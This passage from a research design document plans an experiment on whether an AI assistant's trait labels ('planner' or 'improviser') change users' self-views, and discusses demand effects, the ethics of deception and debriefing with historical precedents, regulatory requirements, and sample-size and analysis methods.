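For this reason, the bracketing method works best alongside the separate surveys. If participants don't connect the questionnaire with the assistant, they can infer little from the label about what the survey team wants, and a weak signal can be enough. To check that the signal worked, the researchers can then ask participants whether the survey team hoped for high or low planning scores. If many people in the planner arm still say "high" after the lower signal, the range isn't reliable.

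The signals also don't cover what the assistant would like to hear. Telling participants that the assistant expects them to score high would amount to giving them another label. Separating the surveys is the main protection against answers meant to please the assistant.

### People who only read about the trial

Orne also suggested asking people who hadn't taken part in an experiment how they would have behaved. The researcher explains the procedure, shows them the materials and has them complete the final tests as if they had taken part. Anyone who can predict the result this way could also have produced it on purpose. Orne later called such groups quasi-controls, a term in the title of a 1969 chapter listed on the University of Pennsylvania's *Martin Theodore Orne* page.

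For the planner trial, the researchers could recruit 300 people from the same pool and have them rate their own planning. Each person would then read a description of the eight weeks, with a dozen sample messages from either the planner or the improviser arm, and answer the planning items again as if they had received those messages from the assistant.

If readers of the planner version rate themselves 0.5 points higher than readers of the improviser version, demand could explain the trial's 0.25-point difference, but the readers may also have correctly predicted a real effect. If the readers' ratings barely differ, demand is a less likely explanation. The most useful result would be a pattern that the readers fail to predict. For example, they might expect everyone to move toward the label, while in the trial only people who had been unsure of their self-view did.

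A stricter version uses people who pretend. In Orne's research, people who couldn't be hypnotized pretended to be and fooled experienced hypnotists. In the planner trial, researchers could ask some people who had never heard a label to complete the "I am" sentences as if an assistant had called them planners for two months. If coders couldn't tell these sentences from those of the real planner arm, the real arm's sentences would be poor evidence that people weren't just answering to please.

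### How large the problem is likely to be

The most reassuring evidence comes from Mummolo and Peterson, who repeated five well-known political science experiments with more than 12,000 people and told a random selection of them what the researchers expected to find. The treatment effects were about the same as among people who weren't told. The researchers then offered some participants $0.25 for answers that supported the hypothesis. On Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks, this raised one effect by 14 percentage points and another by about 5. In the samples from a commercial survey company, the money made no difference.

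Mummolo and Peterson may have found so little because many participants weren't paying attention. Telling participants the hypothesis raised the share who could later identify it by only about 10 to 22 percentage points on Mechanical Turk, and by less in the commercial samples. Mummolo and Peterson suggest this explanation themselves, and Sood argues for it in *hey participants in survey experiments arent paying attention* (2019).

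Winichakul, Lezama and colleagues (2024), in *The Effect of Experimenter Demand on Inference*, tested whether a dishonest researcher could erase or reverse well-known results by using the strong signals to push two conditions in opposite directions. In one test, 236 students said what they would pay for a chance of winning $10. On average, they offered $1.87 for a 10% chance, which was worth $1, and $6.33 for a 90% chance, which was worth $9. Requests to bid lower on the first and higher on the second didn't remove this pattern, and the other established effects also survived. But where the true difference was close to zero, opposite signals produced false positives in the larger online samples. The planner trial is more like this last case, because its labels push the two arms in opposite directions and may have no real effect.

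*How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?* (de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2026) reviews the economics literature and concludes that the effects are likely to have limited impact and that good design is normally enough to address them. An earlier review, Vesterlund's *Experimenter Demand Effects*, suggests that economists may have found few such effects partly because they take so many precautions. The low rates therefore don't show that a study would be safe without such precautions.

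Effects tend to be larger when the request is more direct or the experimenter is present. The strong signals had more than four times the effect of the weak ones. De Quidt and colleagues also cite an experiment in Sierra Leone in which the presence of a white foreigner changed how much people gave away. Participants in an online survey usually see one version of a text for a few minutes, with nobody watching. Even those who want to help have to work out what the researchers are comparing and which answer would support their hypothesis.

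Few of these obstacles would apply to the planner trial. Its participants hear the label repeatedly, in conversation, from an assistant that remembers them, and they can confirm it by ticking "agree". They may also find it easier to adjust a vague rating of their own planning than an opinion about war or welfare. The evidence that people often don't try to confirm the hypothesis, even when they know it, is still encouraging.

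The weak signals give a rough estimate of how large a difference demand alone could produce. If "planner" worked like the higher signal in one arm and "improviser" like the lower signal in the other, that difference would be about 0.13 standard deviations. A real effect of the labels might be no larger. If the trial finds a difference of this size, the restaurant vouchers and friends' ratings will matter more.

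## Which labels may be assigned, and what participants must be told

If the planner trial's hypothesis is true, some participants will adopt the label, which means the trial will change how they see themselves even after the labeling stops. Ethics committees usually want researchers to show that a study will have no lasting effect on anyone, but a lasting effect is this trial's main outcome. If the label is also false, the researchers will have caused that effect by deceiving people.

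The average effect will probably be small, and many people would be glad to see themselves as better planners. But a few participants could still change a great deal, and nobody knows beforehand which ones.

The content of a label such as "You're an anxious person" may upset a user even if the label is true and she hears it only once, so the remedy is to choose another label. A false label can also mislead her about herself, even if it sounds pleasant. For example, someone who wrongly believes she is a good judge of character may trust the wrong people.

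Acting on a label can do harm too. A man who hears that he is an improviser may put off buying his train ticket until the morning of the trip and pay three times as much. The assistant can prevent some of this harm by never mentioning or using the label in advice about money, health or deadlines. Finally, the debriefing can harm even a participant who never believed the label. She may feel foolish when she learns that the researchers deceived her, or stop trusting assistants that are honest with her.

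### What happened in earlier experiments

In 1939, Mary Tudor, a master's student at the University of Iowa, tested whether labels affect how fluently children speak, using 22 children in an orphanage. *The Tudor Study* (Ambrose and Yairi, 2002) re-examined her thesis. Over eight or nine sessions, Tudor told six children who spoke normally that they were starting to stutter. Her script included the line "Don't ever speak unless you can do it right." She also gave the orphanage staff the false diagnosis and asked them to correct the children, but the staff mostly ignored her.

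Ambrose and Yairi found no significant change in the children's recorded speech, and none of the judges who listened at the end described any of the six as stuttering. But Tudor wrote in her notes that all six had become reluctant to speak and "accepted the fact that there was something definitely wrong with their speech". She hadn't recorded how they behaved beforehand, so nobody can tell how much of this the label caused. Iowa agreed in 2007 to pay six plaintiffs $925,000, and Los Angeles Times' *State to pay 6 subjects in stuttering case* reports that they described lifelong psychological and emotional scars. They had originally asked for $13.5 million, according to ABA Journal's *Stutter Study Settlement is $925,000*.

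Tudor measured fluency, but the children's silence may have been the real harm. The planner trial should therefore measure general wellbeing as well as planning, starting before anyone hears a label. Tudor also kept telling five children who did stutter that they stuttered, to see whether this affected their speech. Ambrose and Yairi point out that critics of the study had not objected to this part. This part shows that a label isn't acceptable to assign just because it is true.

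In Kraut's charity experiment, the "uncharitable" label came with a card that read "Uncharitable people give excuses and refuse to help others. Are you one?" Only people who later mentioned the insult got an apology, but someone who had believed the canvasser might never have brought it up. In the planner trial, everyone should get the full explanation without having to ask.

The dating site OkCupid gave users false information about how well they suited each other. Rudder (2014), in *We Experiment On Human Beings!*, defended the practice by arguing that anyone who uses the internet is in hundreds of experiments at any given time. According to The Week's *OkCupid*, people with a 30% match sent more first messages in one test when the site told them they were a 90% match. The site also told some people with a 90% match that they weren't compatible.

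In Zwillich and Rudder's *It's Not OK Cupid*, Rudder says that OkCupid notified every user who had sent a message after being shown a false match percentage. If it told only those users, anyone who saw a falsely low figure and decided not to write never found out that it was false. The researchers in the planner trial should use the list of label assignments to decide whom to debrief, since a label may also have led someone to do nothing.

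Facebook's emotional contagion experiment drew ethical objections even though it involved no false statements. For one week in January 2012, the company filtered some of the positive or negative posts out of people's news feeds. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock reported the results for 689,003 users in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (2014). The users' own posts shifted slightly in the same direction as their feeds. Bit by Bit's *Emotional Contagion* describes the two main objections, which were that nobody had consented beyond accepting the terms of service and that the study had no meaningful outside review. PNAS, which had published the paper, later issued an *Editorial Expression of Concern* about informed consent and the chance to opt out.

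People were angry because they hadn't agreed to take part, even though the effect was tiny. A company that ran the planner trial on its own users would face the same objection if it treated the fact that they had left a memory setting on as consent.

*Can AI Change Your View* (2025) describes the most recent case, which is also the closest to an experiment on AI assistants. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used AI accounts to comment on 1,061 posts in r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. In one of the three arms, a language model first inferred the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from up to 100 of their earlier posts and comments. The researchers did not tell the posters or the forum's moderators about the study, which they planned to disclose when it ended. Some accounts posed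 as a rape victim or a trauma counsellor, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025).

The university's ethics committee had advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the forum's rules. This advice wasn't binding, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. The researchers later admitted breaking the forum's rule against AI comments. They also claimed in their instructions to the profiling model that the users "have provided informed consent". The lead researcher received a formal warning, Reddit threatened legal action, and the team decided not to publish.

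The profiling made comments only slightly more persuasive. Those that used the inferred traits changed the poster's mind 18% of the time, compared with 17% for those that didn't. The researchers checked that every comment was harmless before posting it, but much of the damage was to trust in the forum, which they couldn't detect by reading comments one at a time. Retraction Watch quotes Sara Gilbert, a researcher at Cornell, who asked whether people would still trust that they weren't talking to bots. A moderator said the forum is happy to help researchers who ask first.

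The researchers running the planner trial should therefore get approval for the exact labels and scripts, and go back to the committee before changing them. They also shouldn't infer more about participants than the trial requires.

### Why debriefing may not undo a label

Psychologists usually deal with deception by telling people the truth afterwards. Ross, Lepper and Hubbard (1975), in *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception*, showed that this can fail. Across two experiments, 60 high school girls and 144 female undergraduates tried an unfamiliar task and heard that they had done well or badly. The experimenters had chosen these results at random, and later told the participants so. Many participants still judged their ability as though the results had been real. In the second experiment, observers who had watched the feedback and listened to the debriefing also kept judging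 the participants' ability that way.

A longer explanation, which Ross and his colleagues called process debriefing, worked better. The experimenter also discussed how a belief can survive after the evidence for it is gone, and this was generally enough to remove the false self-perceptions.

This is probably because people find their own support for what they hear. A student who believes she did well may remember that she has always been perceptive, and she still has that memory after she learns the score was meaningless. Anderson, Lepper and Ross (1980), in *Perseverance of Social Theories*, tested this with beliefs about other people. Participants read two invented case studies suggesting that risk-takers make either better or worse firefighters, and some then wrote an explanation of the connection. Participants tended to keep their beliefs after learning that the cases were fictitious,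 and writing an explanation seemed to make those beliefs more persistent.

McFarland, Cheam and Buehler (2007) found that false test feedback stopped affecting how people saw themselves when they learned that the test was bogus, not just their score. For the planner trial, this suggests telling participants that the assistant never assessed their character.

Debriefing is harder in this trial than in these experiments because the assistant supports the label with real events. Ross and colleagues could tell a student that her score meant nothing, but a participant in the planner arm really did ask for a packing list two weeks early, and the assistant has reminded her of it. Researchers have to show her that the software picked that request because it fitted the label, and the best way is to show her the requests she made that fitted the other label.

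She may also have produced new evidence for the label. If it has led her to book restaurants early for two months, she now does plan her evenings. The researchers can't undo that, and if she likes the change they have no obvious reason to try. But they must tell her where the idea came from, so that she can decide what to do with it.

### A debriefing for the planner trial

Each participant should get the debriefing as soon as she has finished her last questionnaire. For someone in the planner arm, it might read:

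> This study tested whether people come to see themselves the way an AI assistant describes them. Our assistant sometimes called you a planner, but a computer chose that word at random and could just as easily have chosen "improviser". The assistant never assessed your character. The requests it reminded you of were real, but our software picked them to fit the word. You asked for a packing list two weeks early, but you also asked for dinner ideas an hour before your guests arrived. Below are more of your requests, including some that fit each word. Knowing this may not cancel the effect. In earlier experiments, people who learned that feedback about them was false often kept believing it. When somebody tells us what we are like, we think of times when it was true, and we still remember those times after learning that the description had no basis. We'd like you to take a minute to think of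 a recent occasion when "planner" would have been the wrong word for you. We have deleted "User is a planner" from the assistant's memory, which you can open now to check, and removed the sentences that used the label from the old chats it can read. Our research records are separate. You can withdraw yours until the date below, and we will pay you whether or not you do. We didn't tell you this at the start because you might then have answered differently. If it bothers you, you can talk to someone who doesn't work on the study.

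The text for the improviser arm should be the same with the words swapped. People in the no-label arm need a shorter version. If the trial includes people whose label was false, the researchers must tell them so plainly in the debriefing.

Even after the software deletes the stored trait, the assistant could pick up the label again from old chats, so the software should also clear any summaries and search indexes made from those chats. A tester should then start a new conversation and ask the assistant what it knows about the user's character. If participants told their usual assistant about the label, they may want to check its memory too.

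A week later, the researchers can ask the planning questions again. If the difference between the arms has fallen from 0.25 points to nearly zero, that is mildly reassuring but not proof, because participants now know the study's purpose and may be giving the answer that seems correct. Anyone who still feels troubled should get to talk with a person.

The friends who rated the participants also took part without knowing the study's purpose, so the researchers should explain it to them too. The researchers shouldn't tell a friend which label the participant received unless the participant agrees.

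### What the rules require

In the United States, the federal regulations known as the Common Rule apply to government-funded research, and many universities follow them more widely. They include an exemption for "benign behavioral interventions" with adults. The intervention must be brief, harmless, painless and unlikely to have a significant adverse lasting impact, and the researchers must have no reason to think participants will find it offensive or embarrassing. If the researchers mislead participants about the study's nature or purpose, the participants must have agreed in advance to being unaware or misled.

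The planner trial wouldn't qualify for this exemption, since eight weeks isn't brief. It would need approval from an institutional review board, the American form of ethics committee. A board can let researchers leave out some of the usual consent information if the risk is minimal, the research couldn't practicably be done otherwise, and the omission won't harm participants' rights or welfare. Where appropriate, researchers must give participants the missing information afterwards.

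Minimal risk means roughly the risk that people meet in daily life or in routine tests. Researchers could fairly argue that a mild label such as "you're a planner" is an ordinary experience, since assistants already describe their users. That argument would be weak for "you struggle with self-control", because a common remark can still be hurtful.

Psychologists must also follow standard 8.07 of the American Psychological Association's ethics code, which allows deception only if the study has significant prospective value and no effective alternative without deception is feasible. They may not deceive participants about research reasonably expected to cause physical pain or severe emotional distress. They must explain any deception as early as feasible, and no later than the end of data collection, and let participants withdraw their data.

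The requirement about alternatives is a strong reason not to use false labels, since researchers can learn much of what they want by using true or plausible labels, or by withholding labels that an assistant already has. The requirement about timing makes the optional six-month questionnaire harder to justify, because participants would wait an extra three months to learn what had happened to them.

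Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a stored trait is personal data if it concerns an identifiable person, even when it is wrong. Organizations must keep personal data accurate, so knowingly writing a false label into someone's profile is difficult to defend. A label supported by the person's chats is much easier to defend. Stronger restrictions apply to data about health, religion, politics, ethnic origin and sexual orientation, including the kinds of trait that the Zurich team inferred.

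The GDPR also requires researchers who collect data directly from people to tell them who is responsible for the data and what it is for. The main research exception to this duty covers only data from other sources, so it doesn't apply to the trial's questionnaires. Researchers are therefore limited in how far they can disguise the questionnaires as a separate study. They can give the survey its own title and a general description, such as research on everyday habits, but they can't conceal who is responsible for the data or give a false purpose. They should also say at enrolment that they may link answers from different surveys.

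Under the GDPR, participants generally have the right to see their data. EU countries can limit this right when it would seriously impair research, but a participant who asks what the assistant has stored about her should get a truthful answer. The researchers can record that she asked. The UK's version of the GDPR is similar on these points.

The EU's AI Act prohibits AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to materially distort people's behaviour, if this causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Calling someone a planner falls far short of that threshold. The Act also exempts systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research. A purpose-built assistant would probably qualify, but a website that passes messages to a commercial model is less certain to, and a company testing labels in its ordinary product couldn't rely on the exemption.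 Users must also know they are dealing with an AI, which participants in the planner trial would know from the start, unlike the people in the Zurich experiment.

Meeting all these rules doesn't make a label a good choice. The Zurich researchers cited their committee's approval in their paper, but that approval did little to protect them or anyone else.

### How much to tell people beforehand

The researchers have three main options, and each gives up something.

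| Before the trial, participants hear | Scientific cost | Ethical cost |
|---|---|---|
| **Everything:** "The assistant will call you a planner or an improviser at random, and we will see whether you rate yourself differently." | Very high. They know that the label isn't about them and which answers the researchers expect. | None from deception |
| **That there is something they won't hear:** "We can't explain the full purpose yet, and some of what the assistant says may be misleading." | Moderate. Some will distrust what the assistant says about them. | They accept being misled without knowing how |
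| **Only the cover story:** "We are testing an assistant for everyday tasks." | Lowest | They can't refuse something they don't know about |

Full disclosure would leave little effect for the trial to measure. Like the adverts that Summers and colleagues tested, a label probably works only if people believe it reflects their own behaviour. A participant who knows that a computer picked her label at random won't believe that. If she still rated herself as more of a planner, she might just be cooperating with the researchers.

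The cover story would give the clearest scientific result, but the trial doesn't need to conceal that much. If a warning led a fifth of participants to disregard everything the assistant says about them, a label effect of 0.25 points would shrink to 0.20. Both labelled arms would hear the same warning, so the comparison between them would still be fair, but the trial would need about 56% more participants to measure the smaller effect equally well. Recruiting them would be expensive, but the researchers can spend that money instead of concealing more from participants. They can also estimate how many extra participants they need by randomizing the wording of the warning in the pilot.

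The consent form could say:

> The assistant will remember things about you and may describe you. The study's software influences what it remembers and says, and some of this may be misleading. We can't explain the full purpose until the end. You can read, correct or delete what the assistant remembers, and you can leave at any time.

With a plausible label, this is close to the whole truth, since the participant's own requests give the label some support. But "You wanted that packing list two weeks early. You're a planner" still implies that the assistant inferred the label from her behaviour, when a random draw decided which label she would hear. Such a trial therefore involves some deception, though less than one with false labels.

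### Which labels and people to leave out

A trait label should pass several tests before anyone hears it in the trial.

- Pretesters who resemble the participants wouldn't mind hearing it from an assistant. If even one in twenty says that it would upset them, the researchers should find another label.
- It doesn't touch on health, intelligence, religion, politics, sexuality, ethnicity, or how good someone is at their job or as a parent.
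- The participant's own chats contain evidence for it, and for the opposite label.
- She could act on it every day for two months without losing much.

Labels such as "planner" and "improviser", or "someone who likes familiar restaurants" and "someone who likes trying new ones", should be acceptable. "You're someone who avoids conflict" should not be assigned, although it sounds mild and an assistant could easily say it. Without the researchers knowing, a participant might be deciding whether to confront a bullying manager or leave a partner who frightens her, and the label could discourage her.

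The trial should recruit only adults, and nobody who depends on the researchers for a grade or a job. It should also exclude people whose baseline ratings and chats both strongly support one of the two labels, because the other label would be false for them.

Even a mild label could hurt some people. "You're a planner" may sound like mockery to someone who lost a job because of an attention disorder, and it may reinforce another person's compulsion to keep everything in order. People who are grieving or going through a divorce may also be more easily swayed by what an assistant tells them about themselves. The researchers can list such circumstances and ask people not to enrol if any apply, without asking which. That avoids collecting health data, though some people will ignore the request.

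These exclusions may remove the people whom a label would affect most, so a trial that finds no harm doesn't show that labels are safe for everyone who uses an assistant.

### When to stop

A participant can leave the study at any point, or stay and turn off the label by objecting to it. If she says the label has upset her, or her messages suggest serious distress, a person should contact her and offer the full debriefing straight away. Participants who merely stop using the assistant get the debriefing when everyone else does.

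An independent monitor from outside the research team should watch for harm throughout the trial. Unlike the staff who collect the ratings, the monitor needs to know who is in which arm, so that they can compare each label arm with the no-label arm. This comparison matters because some people will have a bad two months whatever the assistant calls them. Suppose each arm has 300 people and, by week 4, 15 people in the no-label arm and 30 in the improviser arm report a marked fall in wellbeing. Chance alone would rarely produce so large a gap, so the trial should pause while the monitor finds out why.

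The researchers should write down such limits before they start, together with these:

- Any serious injury, loss or crisis that the label may have contributed to stops the labelling in every arm until the ethics committee has reviewed the case.
- If the assistant voices a label outside the approved list about someone's character, labelling stops until the researchers have fixed the fault and told the people affected.
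- If the gap in self-rated planning between the two labelled arms exceeds 0.6 standard deviations at week 4, the trial pauses.

The last rule applies even though the researchers were hoping for the gap, because the committee will have approved the trial on the understanding that a label has a small effect. If the effect were larger than that of three months of daily coaching, nobody would have assessed the real risk.

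### Whether a false label is ever justified

Researchers who want to use false labels can point out that assistants already mislabel users by mistake, as the poorly supported entries in Dash and colleagues' study suggest. Nobody screens those users, watches them for harm or explains the mistake afterwards. A few hundred consenting adults who were each given one mild false label, under supervision, would be at less risk than many ordinary users. Researchers can use plausible labels to test whether an assistant tips people one way when the evidence is mixed, but they need false ones to test directly whether it can change someone's self-view against the evidence, which is useful to know about an assistant that makes mistakes.

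Opponents of assigning false labels question whether the labels are reversible. Adoption is by definition a change that persists, so researchers who call a false label reversible are assuming either that participants won't adopt it or that debriefing will undo the adoption, and they can't know this before testing it. Participants who agree to unspecified deception also haven't agreed to leave with a mistaken belief about who they are, and many would probably think this needed separate permission. Companies mislabel people by mistake, but that doesn't justify researchers doing it on purpose. Rudder's defence of OkCupid had the same weakness, since people who are already in hundreds of experiments haven't agreed to another.

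The objection rules out false labels in a first trial, because plausible labels can answer most of the question with less deception. It is a weaker reason to ban false labels permanently. The first trial will show how large the effect is and whether the arms still differ after the debriefing. If people adopt plausible labels and the debriefing doesn't remove the difference, nobody should test false ones. If the debriefing works, a small second trial with false labels could be defensible, provided that participants' baseline ratings lean moderately toward improvising, they have agreed that the assistant may tell them something untrue about themselves, and they hear the truth within days of their last questionnaire.

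## How many participants are needed and how to analyse the results

A trial that misleads people for two months should be large enough to give a clear answer. The main comparison in the planner trial is between the planner and improviser arms at week 12. The number of participants needed depends mostly on the smallest difference the researchers want to detect.

### The smallest effect worth detecting

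Researchers usually express a difference as *d*, the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread. If planning ratings have a standard deviation of 0.8 points on the five-point scale, a *d* of 0.2 is a gap of 0.16 points. That gap would appear if about two thirds of the people called planners raised one of their four answers by one point.

In *Sample Size Justification*, Lakens (2022) distinguishes the smallest effect that would interest researchers from the effect they expect to find. Planning around the expected effect is risky because expectations are often too high. For example, in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. They chose that number to detect an effect of at least 0.3,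 but the longer break reduced loneliness by only 0.10 standard deviations. The result was still statistically significant (p = 0.03), but if the true effect is 0.10, a second trial of the same size would fail to detect it about four times in ten.

In medicine, patients can help to set the threshold. *Making 'null effects' informative* gives the example of back pain rated on a 100-millimetre scale, where patients say they feel "slightly better" rather than "equal" once their rating has changed by 9 millimetres. A pilot of the planner trial could have people rate themselves twice, ask them whether they now plan slightly more than before, and measure how far the ratings moved among those who say yes.

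Until somebody has done that, 0.2 is a reasonable choice. It is somewhat larger than the 0.13 that answers given to please could produce alone, and about half the change in organization after three months of daily coaching. Chatbots can also have effects of this size. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), people discussed personal matters with a chatbot for three weeks, and those with an agreeable chatbot ended up 0.20 standard deviations less satisfied with their social lives than those with a neutral one. An effect smaller than 0.2 might still matter across millions of users, but in this trial it would be hard to distinguish from the effect of answers given to please.

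The 0.2 is the difference between the groups given opposite labels. If each label contributes half, "planner" differs from no label by only 0.1, and detecting that difference takes four times as many people per arm. The trial's comparisons with the no-label arm will therefore be much less certain than its main result.

### Working out the number

The number of participants in each labelled arm is

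*n* = 2 × (*z* for significance + *z* for power)² × (1 − *r*²) / *d*².

Both *z* values are numbers of standard errors. A standard error is the typical amount by which an estimate misses the truth by chance. A two-sided test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of finding a difference, in either direction, when there is none. To count as a difference, the estimate must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. Power is the chance of detecting a real effect of size *d*. For 90% power, the true effect must be 1.28 standard errors beyond that threshold, or 3.24 standard errors from zero.

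With *n* people per arm, the standard error of a difference between two averages is √(2/*n*) standard deviations, so more participants make it smaller. Setting 3.24 × √(2/*n*) equal to 0.2 gives *n* = 526.

The term (1 − *r*²) reduces this number because most of the variation in planning ratings at week 12 comes from differences that existed before the trial. Here *r* is the correlation between people's baseline and final ratings. If *r* = 0.8, the baseline accounts for 0.8² = 64% of the variation. Only the other 36% can obscure the label's effect, so the trial needs 36% of 526 people, or 190. Borm, Fransen and Lemmens (2007) derived this formula in *A simple sample size formula for analysis of covariance* and checked it with simulated trials. They also show that subtracting each person's baseline from her final rating is less efficient. That method would need 211 people here, and at *r*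 = 0.5 it would not reduce the number at all.

An *r* of 0.8 is optimistic for a single questionnaire. In *Sample size estimation for randomised controlled trials with repeated assessment*, Walters, Jacques and colleagues (2019) calculated 464 correlations between repeated questionnaires from 20 health trials. The average was 0.50, and the correlations fell as the gap between questionnaires grew. Personality should be steadier than the health of people in treatment, and most participants in the planner trial answer questions about planning twice before it starts. If each early rating correlates with the final one at 0.76, as Soto and John found for organization over eight weeks, the average of the two early ratings should correlate with the final one at about 0.81.

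If *r* turned out to be 0.5, the trial would need 395 people per arm, and with only 190 its power would be about 61%. The same figures apply to the Implicit Association Test, whose scores correlate at about .50 from one occasion to the next. To avoid an underpowered trial, the researchers can recruit in batches and check *r* partway through. *Blinded sample size recalculation in randomized controlled trials with analysis of covariance* (2025) describes a way to update the target sample size without learning which arm anyone is in, so the researchers can't stop early because the result looks good.

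Some people will never hear their label because they rarely use the assistant or never ask a suitable question. If 70% hear it and the rest are unaffected, the average difference between the arms falls from 0.2 to 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14. The required number is inversely proportional to the square of *d*, so it roughly doubles, to 386. Sealed Envelope's *Power (sample size) calculators* make the same adjustment by dividing the original number by 0.7².

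In the planner trial, a quarter of each arm answers no planning questions until week 12 and so has no baseline. Each of these people provides about 36% as much information as someone with a baseline, which raises the target to 460 participants.

Zhao and colleagues lost 20% of their participants by the end of the study and about 30% by a follow-up two weeks later. In *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026), a trial of a single chatbot session, 33% had dropped out after seven days. The planner trial should allow for at least 30% dropout, which means recruiting at least 658 people to finish with 460.

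| Step, each added to the one before | Participants per labelled arm |
|---|---|
| Compare week 12 ratings alone | 526 |
| Adjust for baseline (*r* = 0.8) | 190 |
| Only 70% hear the label (*d* = 0.14) | 386 |
| A quarter have no baseline | 460 |
| 30% don't answer at week 12 | 658 |

Three arms of that size need 1,974 people. Researchers who can't afford that many should calculate what effect they could detect with the number their budget allows. With 300 people per arm and the same allowances, the trial would have 90% power only if the label changed the outcome by about 0.3 standard deviations among those who heard it. A trial of that size might still be worth running, provided that a null result isn't presented as proof that labels do nothing, since the trial could miss an effect of 0.2.

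### The main analysis

The main result is the intention-to-treat effect at week 12, adjusted for baseline. The researchers fit this equation to the ratings:

week 12 rating = *a* + *b* × planner arm + *c* × no-label arm + *g* × baseline + noise.

"Planner arm" is 1 for people in that arm and 0 for everyone else, and "no-label arm" is coded the same way. The coefficient *b* is the average difference between people assigned to "planner" and people assigned to "improviser" who started with the same rating.

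The analysis keeps every participant in the arm the software assigned them to, including people who objected to the label or never heard it. Leaving them out would undo the random assignment. This intention-to-treat analysis also estimates what would happen on average if a company's assistant tried to label its users this way.

For the quarter without a baseline, the researchers calculate the plain difference between the arms. They then average the two estimates, giving more weight to the more precise one.

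A second analysis, called a mixed model, describes the full course of the trial:

rating = average for that arm and week + the person's own usual level + noise.

The model estimates a "usual level" for each person, which is high for someone who always rates herself highly, so it doesn't treat her five or six answers as if they came from different people. It also uses the answers of people who leave early. The breakup study's model included all 254 people with a valid baseline, although only 171 of them answered a week later.

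The model should estimate the effect in each week separately, since an effect that builds up and then fades wouldn't follow a straight line. It should also allow answers from neighbouring weeks to be more alike than answers from distant ones. The researchers shouldn't average the weeks into a single effect, because adoption is judged by the result at week 12.

### The effect on people who heard the label

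An intention-to-treat effect of 0.14 averages over people who heard the label and people who didn't. If the second group was unaffected, the whole difference came from the 70% who heard it, and their average effect was

0.14 / 0.7 = 0.20.

This is more trustworthy than comparing people who heard the label with people who didn't, because it still relies on the random assignment. It assumes that anyone who heard their assigned label would also have heard the other one if assigned to it, which is plausible if the software follows the same rules in both arms. Participants should count as having heard the label if they heard it at least once. Counting only those who heard it six times would assume that hearing it five times has no effect. Zhao and colleagues had a similar difficulty because they classed participants as non-compliant if they broke the two-week ban at all, even though someone who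 broke it once still went without AI for most of the fortnight.

The calculation fails if the stored trait affects people who never hear the label. This may happen in the basic trial because the assistant also tailors its replies to the trait. Suppose the tailored replies alone create a difference of 0.07 between the arms, whether or not people hear the label, and hearing it adds 0.10 among the 70% who do. The intention-to-treat effect is 0.07 + 0.7 × 0.10 = 0.14, as before. Dividing by 0.7 again gives 0.20, twice the true effect of hearing the label.

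The final ratings would not reveal the error. The estimate is defensible only in a version of the trial where the assistant states the trait without using it. In the basic trial, researchers should report the intention-to-treat effect without dividing it.

### When people leave

Dropout is most harmful when it differs between arms, as it did among the donors Kraut had praised. Zhao and colleagues designed their one-day comparison group partly to prevent this, but 86% of the two-week group finished, compared with 74% of the one-day group. The bonuses may have contributed, since people could earn $80 for complying in the two-week group and $5.71 in the one-day group.

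A p-value just above 0.05 is quite compatible with a real difference in dropout between conditions, yet researchers often test for one and move on if the result isn't significant. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), an experiment with voice conversations, lost about 29% of its participants and found "no evidence of differential attrition" at p = 0.064, which is weak reassurance. A better argument is that, according to the experiment's logs, 42% of the people who dropped out never opened the web application, so they can't have left because of what the voice agent said.

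Dropout can bias the results even when it is equal in both arms. If habitual improvisers tend to leave after being called planners, and habitual planners after being called improvisers, the planner arm ends up with more planners. Excluding people who guessed the study's purpose can create the same imbalance. The researchers should therefore compare the baseline ratings of the people who remain in each arm. Adjusting for baseline removes much of this bias, but not the part that arises when people with the same baseline rating react differently to the label.

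Lee bounds, a method from economics, show how much the missing people could matter. Suppose that 80% of the planner arm and 72% of the improviser arm answer at week 12, and the difference in average ratings is 0.25 points. Of every 80 people who answered in the planner arm, 8 (10%) would have dropped out if they had been in the improviser arm. Nobody knows which 10% they are, so the researchers recalculate the difference twice, first without the top 10% of the planner arm's ratings and then without only the bottom 10%. If the ratings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.8, the difference would lie between about 0.09 and 0.41.

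By the same arithmetic, a gap in dropout as large as the one in Zhao and colleagues' study could shift an average by up to 0.25 standard deviations before any adjustment for baseline, which is more than their effect of 0.10. They reweighted the data to allow for dropout and got similar results, which helps if their measurements captured why people left.

Lee bounds assume that the labels push dropout in only one direction, which is false if each label drives away the people it doesn't fit. The alternative is to assume the most extreme scores for everyone missing. With 30% missing from each arm, giving the lost planners a 1 and the lost improvisers a 5, then the reverse, produces a range of about −1.0 to 1.4 points, which is too wide to be useful. A more informative approach is to calculate how the missing people would have had to respond to cancel the result, so that readers can judge whether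 that is believable. For the true average difference to be zero, the labels would have had to move the missing people 0.58 points away from their label, more than twice as far as they moved everyone else toward it.

Long follow-ups make all of this harder because many participants don't return. In *Living with AI Companions* (2026), 37% of Character.AI users answered a second survey about a year after the first. The researchers corrected for who returned, but with so many people missing, any correction depends heavily on its assumptions. The planner trial's optional round at six months would need generous payment to be worth running.

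### Several outcomes, and a plan written beforehand

The researchers should test the main outcome, the average of the four planning items at week 12, by itself at the 5% level. They can then test the "I am" sentences, the restaurant voucher and the friends' ratings as a supporting group with a stricter threshold, because each extra outcome adds another chance of a false positive.

With three outcomes, Holm's method requires the smallest p-value to be below 0.05/3 = 0.017, the next below 0.05/2 = 0.025 and the last below 0.05, and the researchers stop at the first failure. If the p-values were 0.01, 0.03 and 0.04, only the first outcome would count as significant, although all three would have passed if tested separately.

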